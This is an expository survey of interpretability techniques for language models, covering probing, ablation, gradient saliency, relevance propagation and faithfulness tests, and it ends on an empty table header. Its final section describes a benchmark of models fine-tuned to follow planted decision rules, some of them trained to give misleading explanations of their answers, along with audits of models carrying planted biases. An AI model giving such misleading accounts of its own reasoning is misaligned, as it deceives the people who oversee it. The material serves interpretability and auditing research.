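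In the online version, Alice sends the first block of labels without any probe. Both then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. With K possible labels and blocks ending at t₁, t₂, …, t_S, the total is

$$L = t_1\log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

where θ_i are the probe's weights after training on the first t_i examples. Suppose there are 20,000 yes-or-no labels, and a probe goes straight from guessing to giving the correct answer a probability of 0.9. If this takes 100 examples, the labels cost about 3,100 bits. If it takes 10,000, they cost about 11,500. Both probes would have the same accuracy at the end.

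The variational version accounts for the probe directly, by adding the bits needed to send its weights to the bits needed to send the labels. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes the two versions as the standard ways of computing code lengths for deep networks. Voita and Titov found that the two agree closely. The table shows their results for ELMo, using an MLP probe with two hidden layers.

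| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags (%) | Online code, real / random tags (kilobits) | Variational code, real / random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before any context) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 | 85 / 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 | 103 / 612 |

At layer 1, the probe's accuracies on the real and random tags differ by less than six points, but the code for the random tags is more than five times as long. At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random tags, but the real tags have a shorter code. Voita and Titov also report that code lengths stayed stable across ten probe settings, so researchers don't have to search for a selective probe.

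The code for the random tags more than doubles in length from layer 0 to layer 2, so code length, like control accuracy, depends on the representation. The two approaches can also favour different layers. In this table, selectivity is higher at layer 2 (7.9 against 5.6), but the real tags have their shortest code at layer 1.

Belinkov cites work by Lovering and colleagues in which models tended to make predictions consistent with a property when the property had a short description length. Ease of extraction is therefore some evidence that a model uses a property, but testing this directly requires changing the hidden states.

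### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed a property from BERT's hidden states and measured how well the model could still predict words. They trained a linear probe and deleted the directions it relied on. For one direction *w* of length 1, this means replacing *h* with

$$h' = h - (h\cdot w)\,w$$

They then trained a new probe on the altered states, deleted its directions too, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection. For comparison, they deleted the same number of random directions.

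In the first experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, and the model's accuracy before any deletion was 94%. All the changes were to the final hidden state, which has 768 coordinates.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (most common label), % | Word prediction after removal, % | After random removal, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 (11.4) | 7.1 | 12.3 |
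| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 (13.2) | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 (31.8) | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named-entity type | 133 | 93.5 (86.1) | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 (58.5) | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probes recovered phrase boundaries well, but deleting the boundary information did no harm. Deleting part of speech did far more damage than deleting random directions. When Elazar and colleagues supplied the correct part-of-speech tags and retrained the output layer, accuracy returned to 93% or more, which suggests they had removed little else of importance. The fall from 94% to 7% for grammatical relations is much weaker evidence than it appears, because the procedure removed nearly the whole hidden state and removing random directions was almost as destructive.

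They conclude that probe accuracy is unrelated to a property's importance, since the rank correlation between the two was close to zero. But they measured importance by the raw fall in word prediction performance, which also depends on how many directions the procedure removed. Subtracting the fall caused by random removal gives a correlation of about 0.58. With only six properties, neither figure is reliable. The phrase boundary result is better evidence because it shows directly that a property can be easy to probe and make no difference to the output.

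That finding also has limits. BERT was trained to predict masked words, and when Elazar and colleagues masked the words, deleting phrase-boundary information lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, slightly more than random deletion did. Both experiments changed only the last hidden state, and earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries. Elazar and colleagues examine that possibility in a separate analysis of BERT's layers.

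### Refitting the probe after an ablation

As a shortcut, many researchers delete only the direction that the original probe found. They conclude that the model needed the property if its accuracy falls, and that it didn't otherwise. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) argues that neither conclusion follows, because the hidden states may still encode the property.

Suppose a hidden state holds the same binary value twice, as *h* = (*y*, *y*), and the probe uses the first coordinate. Setting that coordinate to zero gives (0, *y*). The original probe then fails, but a newly trained one can still read *y* from the second coordinate. The model's accuracy will fall sharply if its later layers use the first coordinate and stay the same if they use the second. Neither outcome shows whether the model needs *y*.

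Jiang tested this on small networks trained to keep track of a changing state. On Parity, the network reports whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. On S₃, it reports the combined result of successive reorderings of three objects, and on Dyck-2, it reports the current nesting depth in a string with two kinds of brackets. Jiang used five architectures, including a transformer, and trained each on every task with four random seeds. When Jiang deleted one direction and retrained the probe, its accuracy stayed within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 cases. In one Mamba network on Parity, accuracy rose from 0.987 to 0.988.

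Jiang then used repeated deletion, as Elazar and colleagues had. The table gives the share of the model's accuracy above chance that was lost.

| Model and task | Directions removed | Loss | Loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, Dyck-2 | 32 | 0.829 | 0.038 |
| Small transformer, Parity | about 96 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Small transformer, S₃ | about 96 | 0.968 | 0.039 |
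| Pythia-160M fine-tuned on Parity | 256 | 0.71 | 0.024 |
| Mamba-130M fine-tuned on Parity | 256 | 0.89 | 0.013 |

Deleting a single direction on Parity and S₃ reduced the small networks' performance by at most 4.9%, so anyone using this shortcut would have concluded that the probed state was irrelevant. Retraining the probe before interpreting an ablation is sound advice and takes almost no extra work.

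The large losses are less surprising on Parity and S₃, where Jiang deleted the directions at the transformer's last layer. On these tasks, the probed property was also the answer the model had to give, so removing everything a linear probe could use was likely to disable the output layer too. Dyck-2 is the better test because Jiang deleted the directions after the first of four layers.

Repeated deletion was also often incomplete. In the fine-tuned models, probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 cases, and even then a nonlinear trace could remain. In one Mamba network on Parity, the linear probes fell to chance, but the model still solved the task perfectly.

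A probe's weights can also be a poor guide to which direction to delete. Suppose the hidden state is (*s* + *n*, *n*), where *s* is the property and *n* is noise. The best linear probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first to cancel the noise, so its weights point along (1, −1). But the two classes differ only along (1, 0). Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, compared a probe's weights with the pattern of activity that goes with its predictions. This pattern was almost identical to the difference between the class averages, but its median cosine similarity with the weights was only 0.30 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.23 on Qwen 2.5 7B, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle.

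### Accurate probes and failed corrections in clinical triage

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether changing a model's hidden states can correct its errors when a probe shows that the model has the information it needs to avoid them. They used 400 short descriptions of patients, of which physicians had classified 144 as hazardous and 256 as benign. Qwen 2.5 7B recognised only 65 of the hazards (45%), but linear probes on its hidden states separated hazardous from benign cases with a cross-validated AUROC of 0.982 at the best layer.

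A study tested four kinds of intervention. One used Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through thousands of named medical concepts that a user can adjust. The others changed Qwen's hidden states, either by using sparse-autoencoder features or by adding a vector at a chosen layer. This vector was the average difference between Qwen's hidden states for hazards it had detected and those for hazards it had missed.

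| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Recognised hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, sparse-autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, vector at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, vector at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
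| Qwen, random vector, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, vector at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The best result still left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. At strength 5, Basu and colleagues' vector did clearly better than a random one, but they made no such comparison at strength 10. The table counts only hazards, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the stronger interventions would cause on benign cases. The sparse-autoencoder result is hard to interpret because the random features also changed nothing, and the intervention may have been too weak to affect the output.

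Basu and colleagues describe a gap of 53 percentage points between Qwen's internal information and its output, but they calculated it by subtracting a 45% detection rate from an AUROC, which is a different kind of quantity. A fairer comparison would use the probe's detection rate at Qwen's false-alarm rate. Their keyword-based scoring also missed some correct answers, and a refined version raised Qwen's detection rate to 73%. The probe also had an advantage because it was trained on cases labelled according to the physicians' idea of a hazard, which included privacy concerns and problems with taking prescriptions. Those don't obviously call for urgent language.

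The probe's score may also mostly reflect the source of the cases rather than their medical content. A single physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 benign ones were real messages from patients' records. A classifier that could only tell the two sources apart would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. The probes scored at least 0.954 at every layer, including the earliest ones, as one would expect if they relied largely on differences in style or vocabulary. Measuring the AUROC within the physician-written cases would help to separate the two explanations.

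The interventions therefore show that these particular changes to the hidden states rarely fixed the output, but they don't establish that Qwen had recognised the hazards it missed. Basu and colleagues suggest using a probe as an independent monitor that flags cases for human review. This can work even if the model doesn't use what the probe detects, as long as the probe's predictions are accurate on new cases from the same source as those it will monitor. Probes are also a strong baseline for new metrics, as in a study of spectral metrics for mathematical proofs.

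### Controls matched to position

Mehrafarin and Konstas asked LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to solve problems from 25 tasks step by step, and saved the hidden state at every token of the written reasoning. They then asked each question again with an instruction to answer immediately, and replaced the last hidden state of that prompt with one of the saved states. If the model now answered correctly, they labelled the saved state "recovering". About 17% of LLaMA's states and 28% of Qwen's received this label. They used a linear probe to predict the label from the saved state.

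They used nested cross-validation and kept all the states for a question in the same fold.

A probe could still do well just by estimating how far into the reasoning a token is, because early states are more often recovering. Two kinds of control probe measured this effect. One was trained to predict a random label assigned to each position. The other was trained on the real labels after they were shuffled among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but broke the link between labels and individual states.

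| Average AUROC over 25 tasks | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Control with a random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Control with labels shuffled within positions | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The probe beat the shuffled control on every task in both models, by an average of 0.28 for LLaMA and 0.26 for Qwen, so position explains only a small part of its performance. The probe's weakest result was 0.524, for Qwen on causal judgement questions.

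Question difficulty could still explain some of the probe's remaining accuracy. If nearly every state for an easy question is labelled as recovering, a probe can score well by recognising easy questions. Shuffling labels across questions also breaks the link between difficulty and label, so this control can't detect the shortcut. Comparing recovering and failed states within the same question would detect it.

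The probes also worked to some extent on tasks they hadn't been trained on, with an average AUROC of 0.663 for LLaMA and 0.630 for Qwen. This suggests that recovering states have something in common across tasks. Mehrafarin and Konstas also built one direction per task from the difference between recovering and failed states, but turning the direct prompt's hidden state towards it didn't improve accuracy on either model. Directions built separately for each question raised accuracy from 46% to 85% on LLaMA and from 52% to 86% on Qwen, but building them required knowing the correct answers.

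## Gradient saliency as a measure of sensitivity to each input token

Gradient saliency measures how quickly a chosen output score changes in response to small changes in each input token's embedding. Unlike a probe, which can recover a property that the model never uses, it starts from the model's output. It needs one forward pass and one backward pass, which uses the chain rule to compute derivatives from the output back through every layer.

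### From a gradient to a score per token

The researcher first chooses the score S to explain, usually the logit of the predicted token or the difference between two logits. After "My name is John, my profession is", the logit of "doctor" may be high partly because any job name would fit the sentence, which raises the logit of "teacher" too. Subtracting the logit of "teacher" cancels this shared part and leaves what favours "doctor" over "teacher". Probabilities are less convenient because the softmax makes each one depend on every logit. For this reason, the software library presented in *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) explains logits by default.

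The gradient for token *i* is a vector with as many entries as the embedding e_i, often thousands. Researchers usually reduce it to one number in one of two ways:

$$g_i = \frac{\partial S}{\partial e_i}, \qquad \text{norm} = \lVert g_i\rVert_2, \qquad \text{gradient times input} = g_i\cdot e_i$$

The norm is the fastest rate at which S can change as the embedding moves. It is never negative, so it can't show whether a token counts for or against the prediction. Gradient times input has a sign, and it estimates how much S would drop if the embedding were set to zero. For a small step δ, S changes by about g_i · δ. Setting the embedding to zero is the step −e_i, so the estimated drop is g_i · e_i.

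The gradient norm and gradient times input can rank tokens differently. Suppose one token has embedding (2, −1) and gradient (0.5, 1), and another has embedding (2, 1) and gradient (0.5, 0). The gradient norms are 1.12 and 0.5, but gradient times input gives 0 and 1. The model is more sensitive to small changes in the first token's embedding, but the estimated effect of setting that embedding to zero is 0.

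### When a local slope misses a real change

Poché and colleagues describe gradients as the limit of infinitesimal perturbations of the input. Deleting a word is a large change, so the gradient predicts its effect only if the slope stays roughly constant between the word's embedding and whatever replaces it.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives a simple function for which this fails:

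$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

The function rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. The gradient at *x* = 2 is 0, even though removing *x* (setting it to 0) lowers the output from 1 to 0, a problem called saturation. Adebayo and colleagues mention multiplying the gradient by the input as a way to address saturation, but *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) points out that the product here is still 2 × 0 = 0.

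Attention can saturate in the same way. The derivative of a softmax weight *a* with respect to its own raw score is *a*(1 − *a*), so if a head gives one token a weight of 0.999, the derivative is about 0.001. A small change in the raw score barely changes the weight, even if blocking that token would change the output a lot. The gradient can still reach the token through its value vector, so the token's total saliency isn't necessarily small.

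**Integrated gradients**, the remedy that the 2017 paper proposes, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the real one and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the drop in output. In general, the scores of all the inputs add up to f(x) − f(x′).

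Integrated gradients scores depend on the baseline. With a baseline of 1.5 in the same example, the whole line lies on the flat part and the score is 0. Text has no obvious baseline, and the points between a zero vector and a word's embedding don't correspond to any word, so the method relies on the model's behaviour on inputs it never saw in training. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) also raises concerns about how much gradients from the flat part of the line affect the total. The method needs a backward pass for every point on the line. With 16 points, it took 6.45 seconds per film review on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, compared with 0.63 seconds for the plain gradient.

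### Relevance propagation

Plain gradients are also noisy in deep networks, where the slope can change sharply between nearby inputs. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over copies of the input with added noise. In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) report that neither SmoothGrad nor integrated gradients solved the problem in large transformers. Their method is a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which keeps the single backward pass but changes the rules for it.

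LRP starts with the output score and treats it as a quantity of relevance to be shared out. Each layer divides the relevance it receives among its inputs, and the total is meant to stay the same. In a linear layer, where z_j is the sum of the contributions W_ji x_i and a bias, the rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{W_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon}\,R_j$$

with a small ε to prevent division by zero. If two inputs contribute 3 and 1 to an output of 4, they receive relevance of 3 and 1. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early versions for transformers used such rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the feed-forward blocks. AttnLRP has rules for both.

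Comparing AttnLRP with gradient times input is the easiest way to see what AttnLRP changes. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) writes a closely related version of AttnLRP as the input multiplied by a gradient with altered local derivatives. The table shows where AttnLRP and gradient times input differ.

| Operation | Gradient times input | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | Proportional to each contribution | The same, apart from ε |
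| Activation function a = g(z) | Uses the slope g′(z) | Passes all the relevance of *a* to *z* |
| Product y = a · v | Credits *y* to both *a* and *v* | Credits half of *y* to each |
| Softmax | Uses the ordinary derivative | Uses the ordinary derivative |

AttnLRP's activation rule matters where an activation function's slope poorly reflects its output. SiLU, which Llama models use, has a slope of 0 at about −1.28, but its value there is −0.28. An ordinary gradient passes nothing back through that point, while AttnLRP still passes relevance back. The product rule prevents double counting when two values are multiplied. If *a* = 0.5 and *v* = 4, their product is 2, but gradient times input credits 2 to each factor, for a total of 4.

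AttnLRP doesn't fix every kind of saturation. In the example function at *x* = 2, the output of 1 comes entirely from the constant, so the linear rule assigns all the relevance to the constant and none to *x*. The softmax rule keeps the ordinary derivative, so it has the same problem when attention is saturated.

Dividing relevance among the factors of a product can also make the scores depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the product of 2, 3 and 4, which is 24. The three inputs receive relevance of 6, 6 and 12 if the network computes (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 if it computes 2 × (3 × 4). Setting any one input to zero removes the whole 24, so the true effect of each is 24, and in this case gradient times input gets all three right. The paper reports the same dependence in two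 small attention networks without a softmax, which computed an identical function in a different order. AttnLRP's scores for the two networks had a correlation of only 0.79. The softmax in an ordinary transformer fixes the order of these multiplications, so this exact ambiguity does not arise there.

They then tested BERT on sentiment classification. They removed one token at a time, recorded the change in the logit, and correlated the changes with each method's scores. They also removed tokens cumulatively, once starting with the least relevant and once starting with the most relevant. The gap between the two results is larger when a method separates relevant from irrelevant tokens well.

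| Method | Correlation with removal, SST | Gap, SST | Correlation with removal, IMDb | Gap, IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Removing one token at a time | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP, an older method, treats the attention weights as constants and passes relevance only through the value vectors. Its correlation on SST is much higher than AttnLRP's, which suggests that passing relevance through the softmax, as AttnLRP does, adds error. You et al. traced most of the difference to the middle and later layers. On IMDb the two methods are nearly equal.

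The last row shows that the two tests measure different things. Directly measuring the effect of removing each token gives a perfect correlation by definition, but AttnLRP and CP-LRP produce better orders for removing many tokens together. The result for integrated gradients may be partly an artefact, because You and colleagues rescaled each text's scores to sum to 1. If they divided signed scores by their total, a negative total would have reversed the sign of the correlation for that text.

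### Tests on randomised models

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both of Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation tests, one with random weights and one with shuffled training labels. Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero during the backward pass, failed, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

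Gradient times input and integrated gradients still produced maps of a bird that looked like the bird after many layers had been randomized. The rank correlation between the original and new maps also stayed high when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores, but fell to about zero almost immediately when they kept the signs. Multiplying by the input explains these results. A black pixel with value 0 scores 0 whatever the gradient is, so the image remains visible even when the gradients are random.

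Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, tested this explanation by computing integrated gradients with and without the multiplication. On images, leaving it out roughly halved the visual similarity between the original and randomised maps. On text, using BERT fine-tuned for sentiment, both versions changed completely after randomisation, with a median cosine similarity near zero. An embedding has no visible shape that could show through in the scores, and summing over its coordinates lets positive and negative products cancel. The failure on images therefore doesn't carry over to token scores, although Kokhlikyan and colleagues averaged their measurements over only ten examples.

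Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, dispute the conclusion about Guided Backpropagation. On a picture with one digit on a black background, the correct map highlights the digit. The map from a random network that preserves the image may also highlight the digit because the image contains nothing else, in which case the two maps agree for reasons unrelated to the method.

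They designed tasks in which the correct saliency map should differ from a random network's. In one, they placed two ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant picture in the trained network and both pictures in the random one. In another task, they added a shape to a digit and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Both methods highlighted the object that each network was trained to name.

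This evidence consists of example maps that Yona and Greenfeld judged by eye, but it shows that Guided Backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. On the original images, a user still couldn't use the method to tell a trained network from a random one.

The verdict can also depend on how a researcher measures similarity. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised a vision transformer completely and compared maps for 28 images.

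| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top 10% of patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Attention rollout (a variant) | 0.861 | 0.158 | 0.259 |
| Gradient attention rollout (a variant) | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |

The last method fails outright by cosine similarity, but its rank correlation suggests that the new map has little to do with the old one. The two measures disagree because the maps are nearly flat. For example, the maps (1.00, 1.01, 0.99) and (1.01, 0.99, 1.00) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999 but a rank correlation of −0.5. The top patches of integrated gradients and rollout still overlap more than the about 0.10 expected by chance. *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses the same kind of test with two measures and deliberately leaves out SSIM, the measure of visual similarity in both Adebayo's and Kokhlikyan's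 experiments.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes passing both tests as necessary but not sufficient for calling a method an explanation. A method that used the model's weights to seed a random number generator and gave each token a random score would pass both tests without explaining anything, because any change to the weights would change every score. Yona and Greenfeld's digit example qualifies the claim that passing is necessary. A method has to respond to the model on some tasks, but the right map for one image may be the same for a trained network and a random one.

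### Deletion and insertion tests

Researchers therefore also check whether high-scoring tokens actually affect the output. In a **deletion** test, they remove tokens one at a time, highest score first, and plot the probability of the original prediction after each step. A good ranking makes the curve fall quickly, so the area under it is small. In an **insertion** test, they start from an empty input and add tokens in the same order, and a good ranking makes the curve rise quickly. *INTERPRETO* provides these two tests as its measures of faithfulness.

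The main fault of both is that the damaged inputs are unlike anything in the training data. A sentence with half its words missing, or with zeros in place of embeddings, may change the output because it is strange rather than because it lacks the important words. The model's response to an empty input also affects the result. If a sentiment classifier assigns a blank text a 0.7 probability of being positive, deleting words from a positive review will not lower the curve much, whatever the order.

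Retraining the model is one way to avoid this problem. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) cites a benchmark by Hooker and colleagues that removes the highest-scoring features from the data and retrains the model, so that damaged inputs become familiar. Several methods did about as well as random rankings. But the retrained model may rely on different features, so its accuracy is indirect evidence about the original. Planted rules also avoid the problem of unfamiliar inputs, because the researcher knows which inputs matter without damaging any. Zhong and colleagues used planted rules to compare gradients with relevance patching, which applies propagation rules to internal components.

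Deletion and insertion tests can also disagree. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) measured how often the predicted class flipped as they removed tokens from film reviews. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the area under the deletion curve was 0.168 for plain gradients and 0.177 for random scores. A larger area is better on this test, so gradients did slightly worse than random scores. On the insertion test, where a smaller area is better, gradients clearly beat random scores, 0.136 to 0.172.

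### Controlling how much text remains

Soft perturbation is an alternative that uses the size of each token's score as well as its rank. Scores must lie between 0 and 1. The test keeps each token's embedding with a probability equal to its score and otherwise replaces it with zeros. Sufficiency measures how closely the model's output distribution still matches the original. For comprehensiveness, the test keeps each embedding with a probability of 1 minus the token's score and measures how far the output distribution moves from the original.

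Huang and Chan found that this favours methods that give high scores overall, because those methods keep more of the text. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, random scores kept 80 tokens on average, compared with 18 for integrated gradients and 21 for plain gradients. Random scores had a sufficiency of 0.132, compared with 0.089 for integrated gradients and 0.087 for plain gradients, because the model received about four times as much text.

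Huang and Chan's correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a target π. Every method then retains the same expected share of the text. For example, with α = 0.5, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which raises their average from 0.37 to 0.53 and keeps their order. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. The table gives averages over five datasets for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and the time per film review on the smaller Llama model.

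| Method | Sufficiency (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Seconds per review (8B model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.510 | 0.377 | – |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.619 | 0.416 | 0.31 |
| Plain gradients | 0.603 | 0.385 | 0.63 |
| Gradient times input | 0.595 | 0.372 | 0.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.601 | 0.366 | 6.45 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.593 | 0.378 | 45.20 |
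| Grad-ELLM | 0.593 | 0.420 | 0.32 |

All the methods beat random scores on sufficiency once the amount of text is equal. But on comprehensiveness, gradient times input and integrated gradients score slightly below random, and plain gradients score barely above it. Raw attention beats all three gradient methods on both measures. On the smaller models, the advantage over random scores appeared only when the test kept more than about half the text. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context or the methods put the most important tokens in the wrong order.

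Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, weights each token's value vector by the gradient and by a softened form of attention. Its lead in comprehensiveness is weaker than it looks. Huang and Chan tuned the number of layers to combine for each model and dataset, using the same scores they reported, and the other methods had no such tuning. On one of the two smaller models, the lead also comes entirely from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Averaged over the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM scores 0.55, while raw attention and Value Zeroing both score 0.57.

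The correction makes the comparison fairer, but Huang and Chan acknowledge that zeroed embeddings are still unnatural inputs. The model can also redirect its attention after losing a token, so they ran a second version that keeps the attention weights from the original text. In that version, plain gradients, gradient times input and the related method DeepLIFT did well on sufficiency.

### How the choice of test changes the ranking

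Poolpol and colleagues examined these choices with a vision transformer they trained to classify breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant lesion. They ran deletion tests on 116 scans. The methods they tested combine gradients with attention weights or internal features, and don't include the plain input gradient. Each column of the table shows results for a different way of removing parts of the image, and lower values are better.

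| Method | Black patches | Each image's minimum intensity | White patches | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, all methods are within about 0.01 of a random ranking, and HiResCAM is slightly worse than random. With attention masking, which stops the model from attending to a patch and leaves the others unchanged, every method differs from random by at least 0.09. Poolpol and colleagues prefer attention masking because the black and white values lie outside the range of the real scans.

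They emphasise that the best method changes from column to column, but this is weak evidence of a real change in order because the top two differ by at most 0.01 and their confidence intervals overlap widely. The same two methods swap places by a similarly small margin when the test covers only the first 30% of the deletion steps. The removal method has a much clearer effect on whether any of the methods being compared appears to work.

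Class specificity changes the ranking most. Attention rollout gives one map for all classes, while a gradient method explains a chosen class. To compare them on equal terms, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each gradient method's maps over the three classes, using absolute gradients so that evidence for and against a class wouldn't cancel. With attention masking, Grad-CAM's score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the random ranking's 0.512, while rollout scored 0.413. Grad-CAM's advantage over rollout on this task therefore seems to depend on knowing which class to explain. People don't normally use the averaged version, so its poor score doesn't count against ordinary Grad-CAM.

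## A head-to-head test on models with planted decision rules

Zhong and colleagues compared gradient saliency and the logit lens on Pando, their benchmark of models with planted decision rules, by measuring how much each method helps predict a model's decisions on new inputs.

### The models and the test

Each of Pando's 720 models is a fine-tuned copy of Gemma-2-2B, a language model with two billion parameters. Each model reads a short description, such as a black 2020 BMW with a leather interior and a price of $50,000, and answers yes or no. The three scenarios are buying a car, choosing a film, and judging whether a request violates a policy. Each scenario has ten fields, five binary and five numeric.

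The answers follow a randomly generated decision tree. A tree of depth *d* uses *d* of the ten fields, and every path tests all *d*. A tree of depth 2 might accept new cars priced under $50,000 and used cars priced over $60,000. A tree of depth 4 has 15 tests and 16 outcomes.

Zhong and colleagues trained each model on 100,000 examples and kept it only if it followed its rule on more than 95% of validation inputs. They made 20 models for each combination of scenario, depth (1 to 4) and explanation condition.

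To test a metric, GPT-5.1 was given ten random inputs, the answers from the model with the planted rule, and the metric's output on those inputs. GPT-5.1 wrote a rule in words, and GPT-4.1 applied it to 90 other inputs. Accuracy is the share of those 90 inputs on which GPT-4.1's prediction matched the model's answer. The baseline, "examples alone", omits the metric's output.

### The elicitation confounder

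A tool that reads a model's internals can seem useful when a direct question would have revealed the same thing. Zhong and colleagues call this the elicitation confounder. Suppose a developer trains a model to favour one brand of car, and an auditor discovers this with a sparse autoencoder. If the model would have named the brand when asked for its reasons, the discovery doesn't show that the auditor needed the tool.

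Pando controls for this with three training conditions. In the faithful condition, models learned to give the real reason after each answer, such as "no, because oversight = High". In the misleading condition, they learned to give a reason from a second tree that shared no fields with the real one. In the no-explanation condition, they learned only to answer. To measure how much questioning the model reveals by itself, Zhong and colleagues started the model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because" and gave GPT-5.1 the next ten tokens instead of a reading of the internals.

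The confounder also appears in other audits. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent looked for biases planted in models that answer clinical questions. Without internal tools, the agent did better on models whose written reasoning openly used the bias more often, with a correlation of 0.79.

### Relevance patching

The best metric in Pando was relevance patching (RelP), a relative of gradient saliency. It began as a shortcut for activation patching, in which a researcher runs the model on two inputs, copies one component's output from the second run into the first, and measures how the answer's score changes. This takes a separate run for every component, so researchers often estimate the change from a gradient:

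$$\hat c = (n' - n)\cdot g$$

Here *n* and *n′* are the component's outputs on the two inputs, and *g* is the gradient of the score with respect to that component. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) replaced *g* with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. Its backward pass treats attention weights as constants, as CP-LRP does, and uses rules like AttnLRP's for activation functions and products.

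They compared both estimates with real activation patching on 100 pairs of sentences in which the model has to name the recipient of a gift. For the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the real effects was 0.006 for ordinary gradients and 0.956 for relevance patching. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs.

Pando uses only the altered backward pass, with no second input. Both metrics score a field by summing the gradient norms of its tokens, so comparing them shows what the propagation rules add to plain gradient saliency.

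### Predicting decisions and finding the fields

The table gives average accuracy over 240 models per condition, with 90% confidence intervals. Circuit tracing follows contributions from feature to feature through the layers. Tree search is an ordinary program that generates 200,000 random trees, keeps those that fit the ten examples, and takes a majority vote.

| Information used | No explanation (%) | Faithful (%) | Misleading (%) |
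|---|---|---|---|
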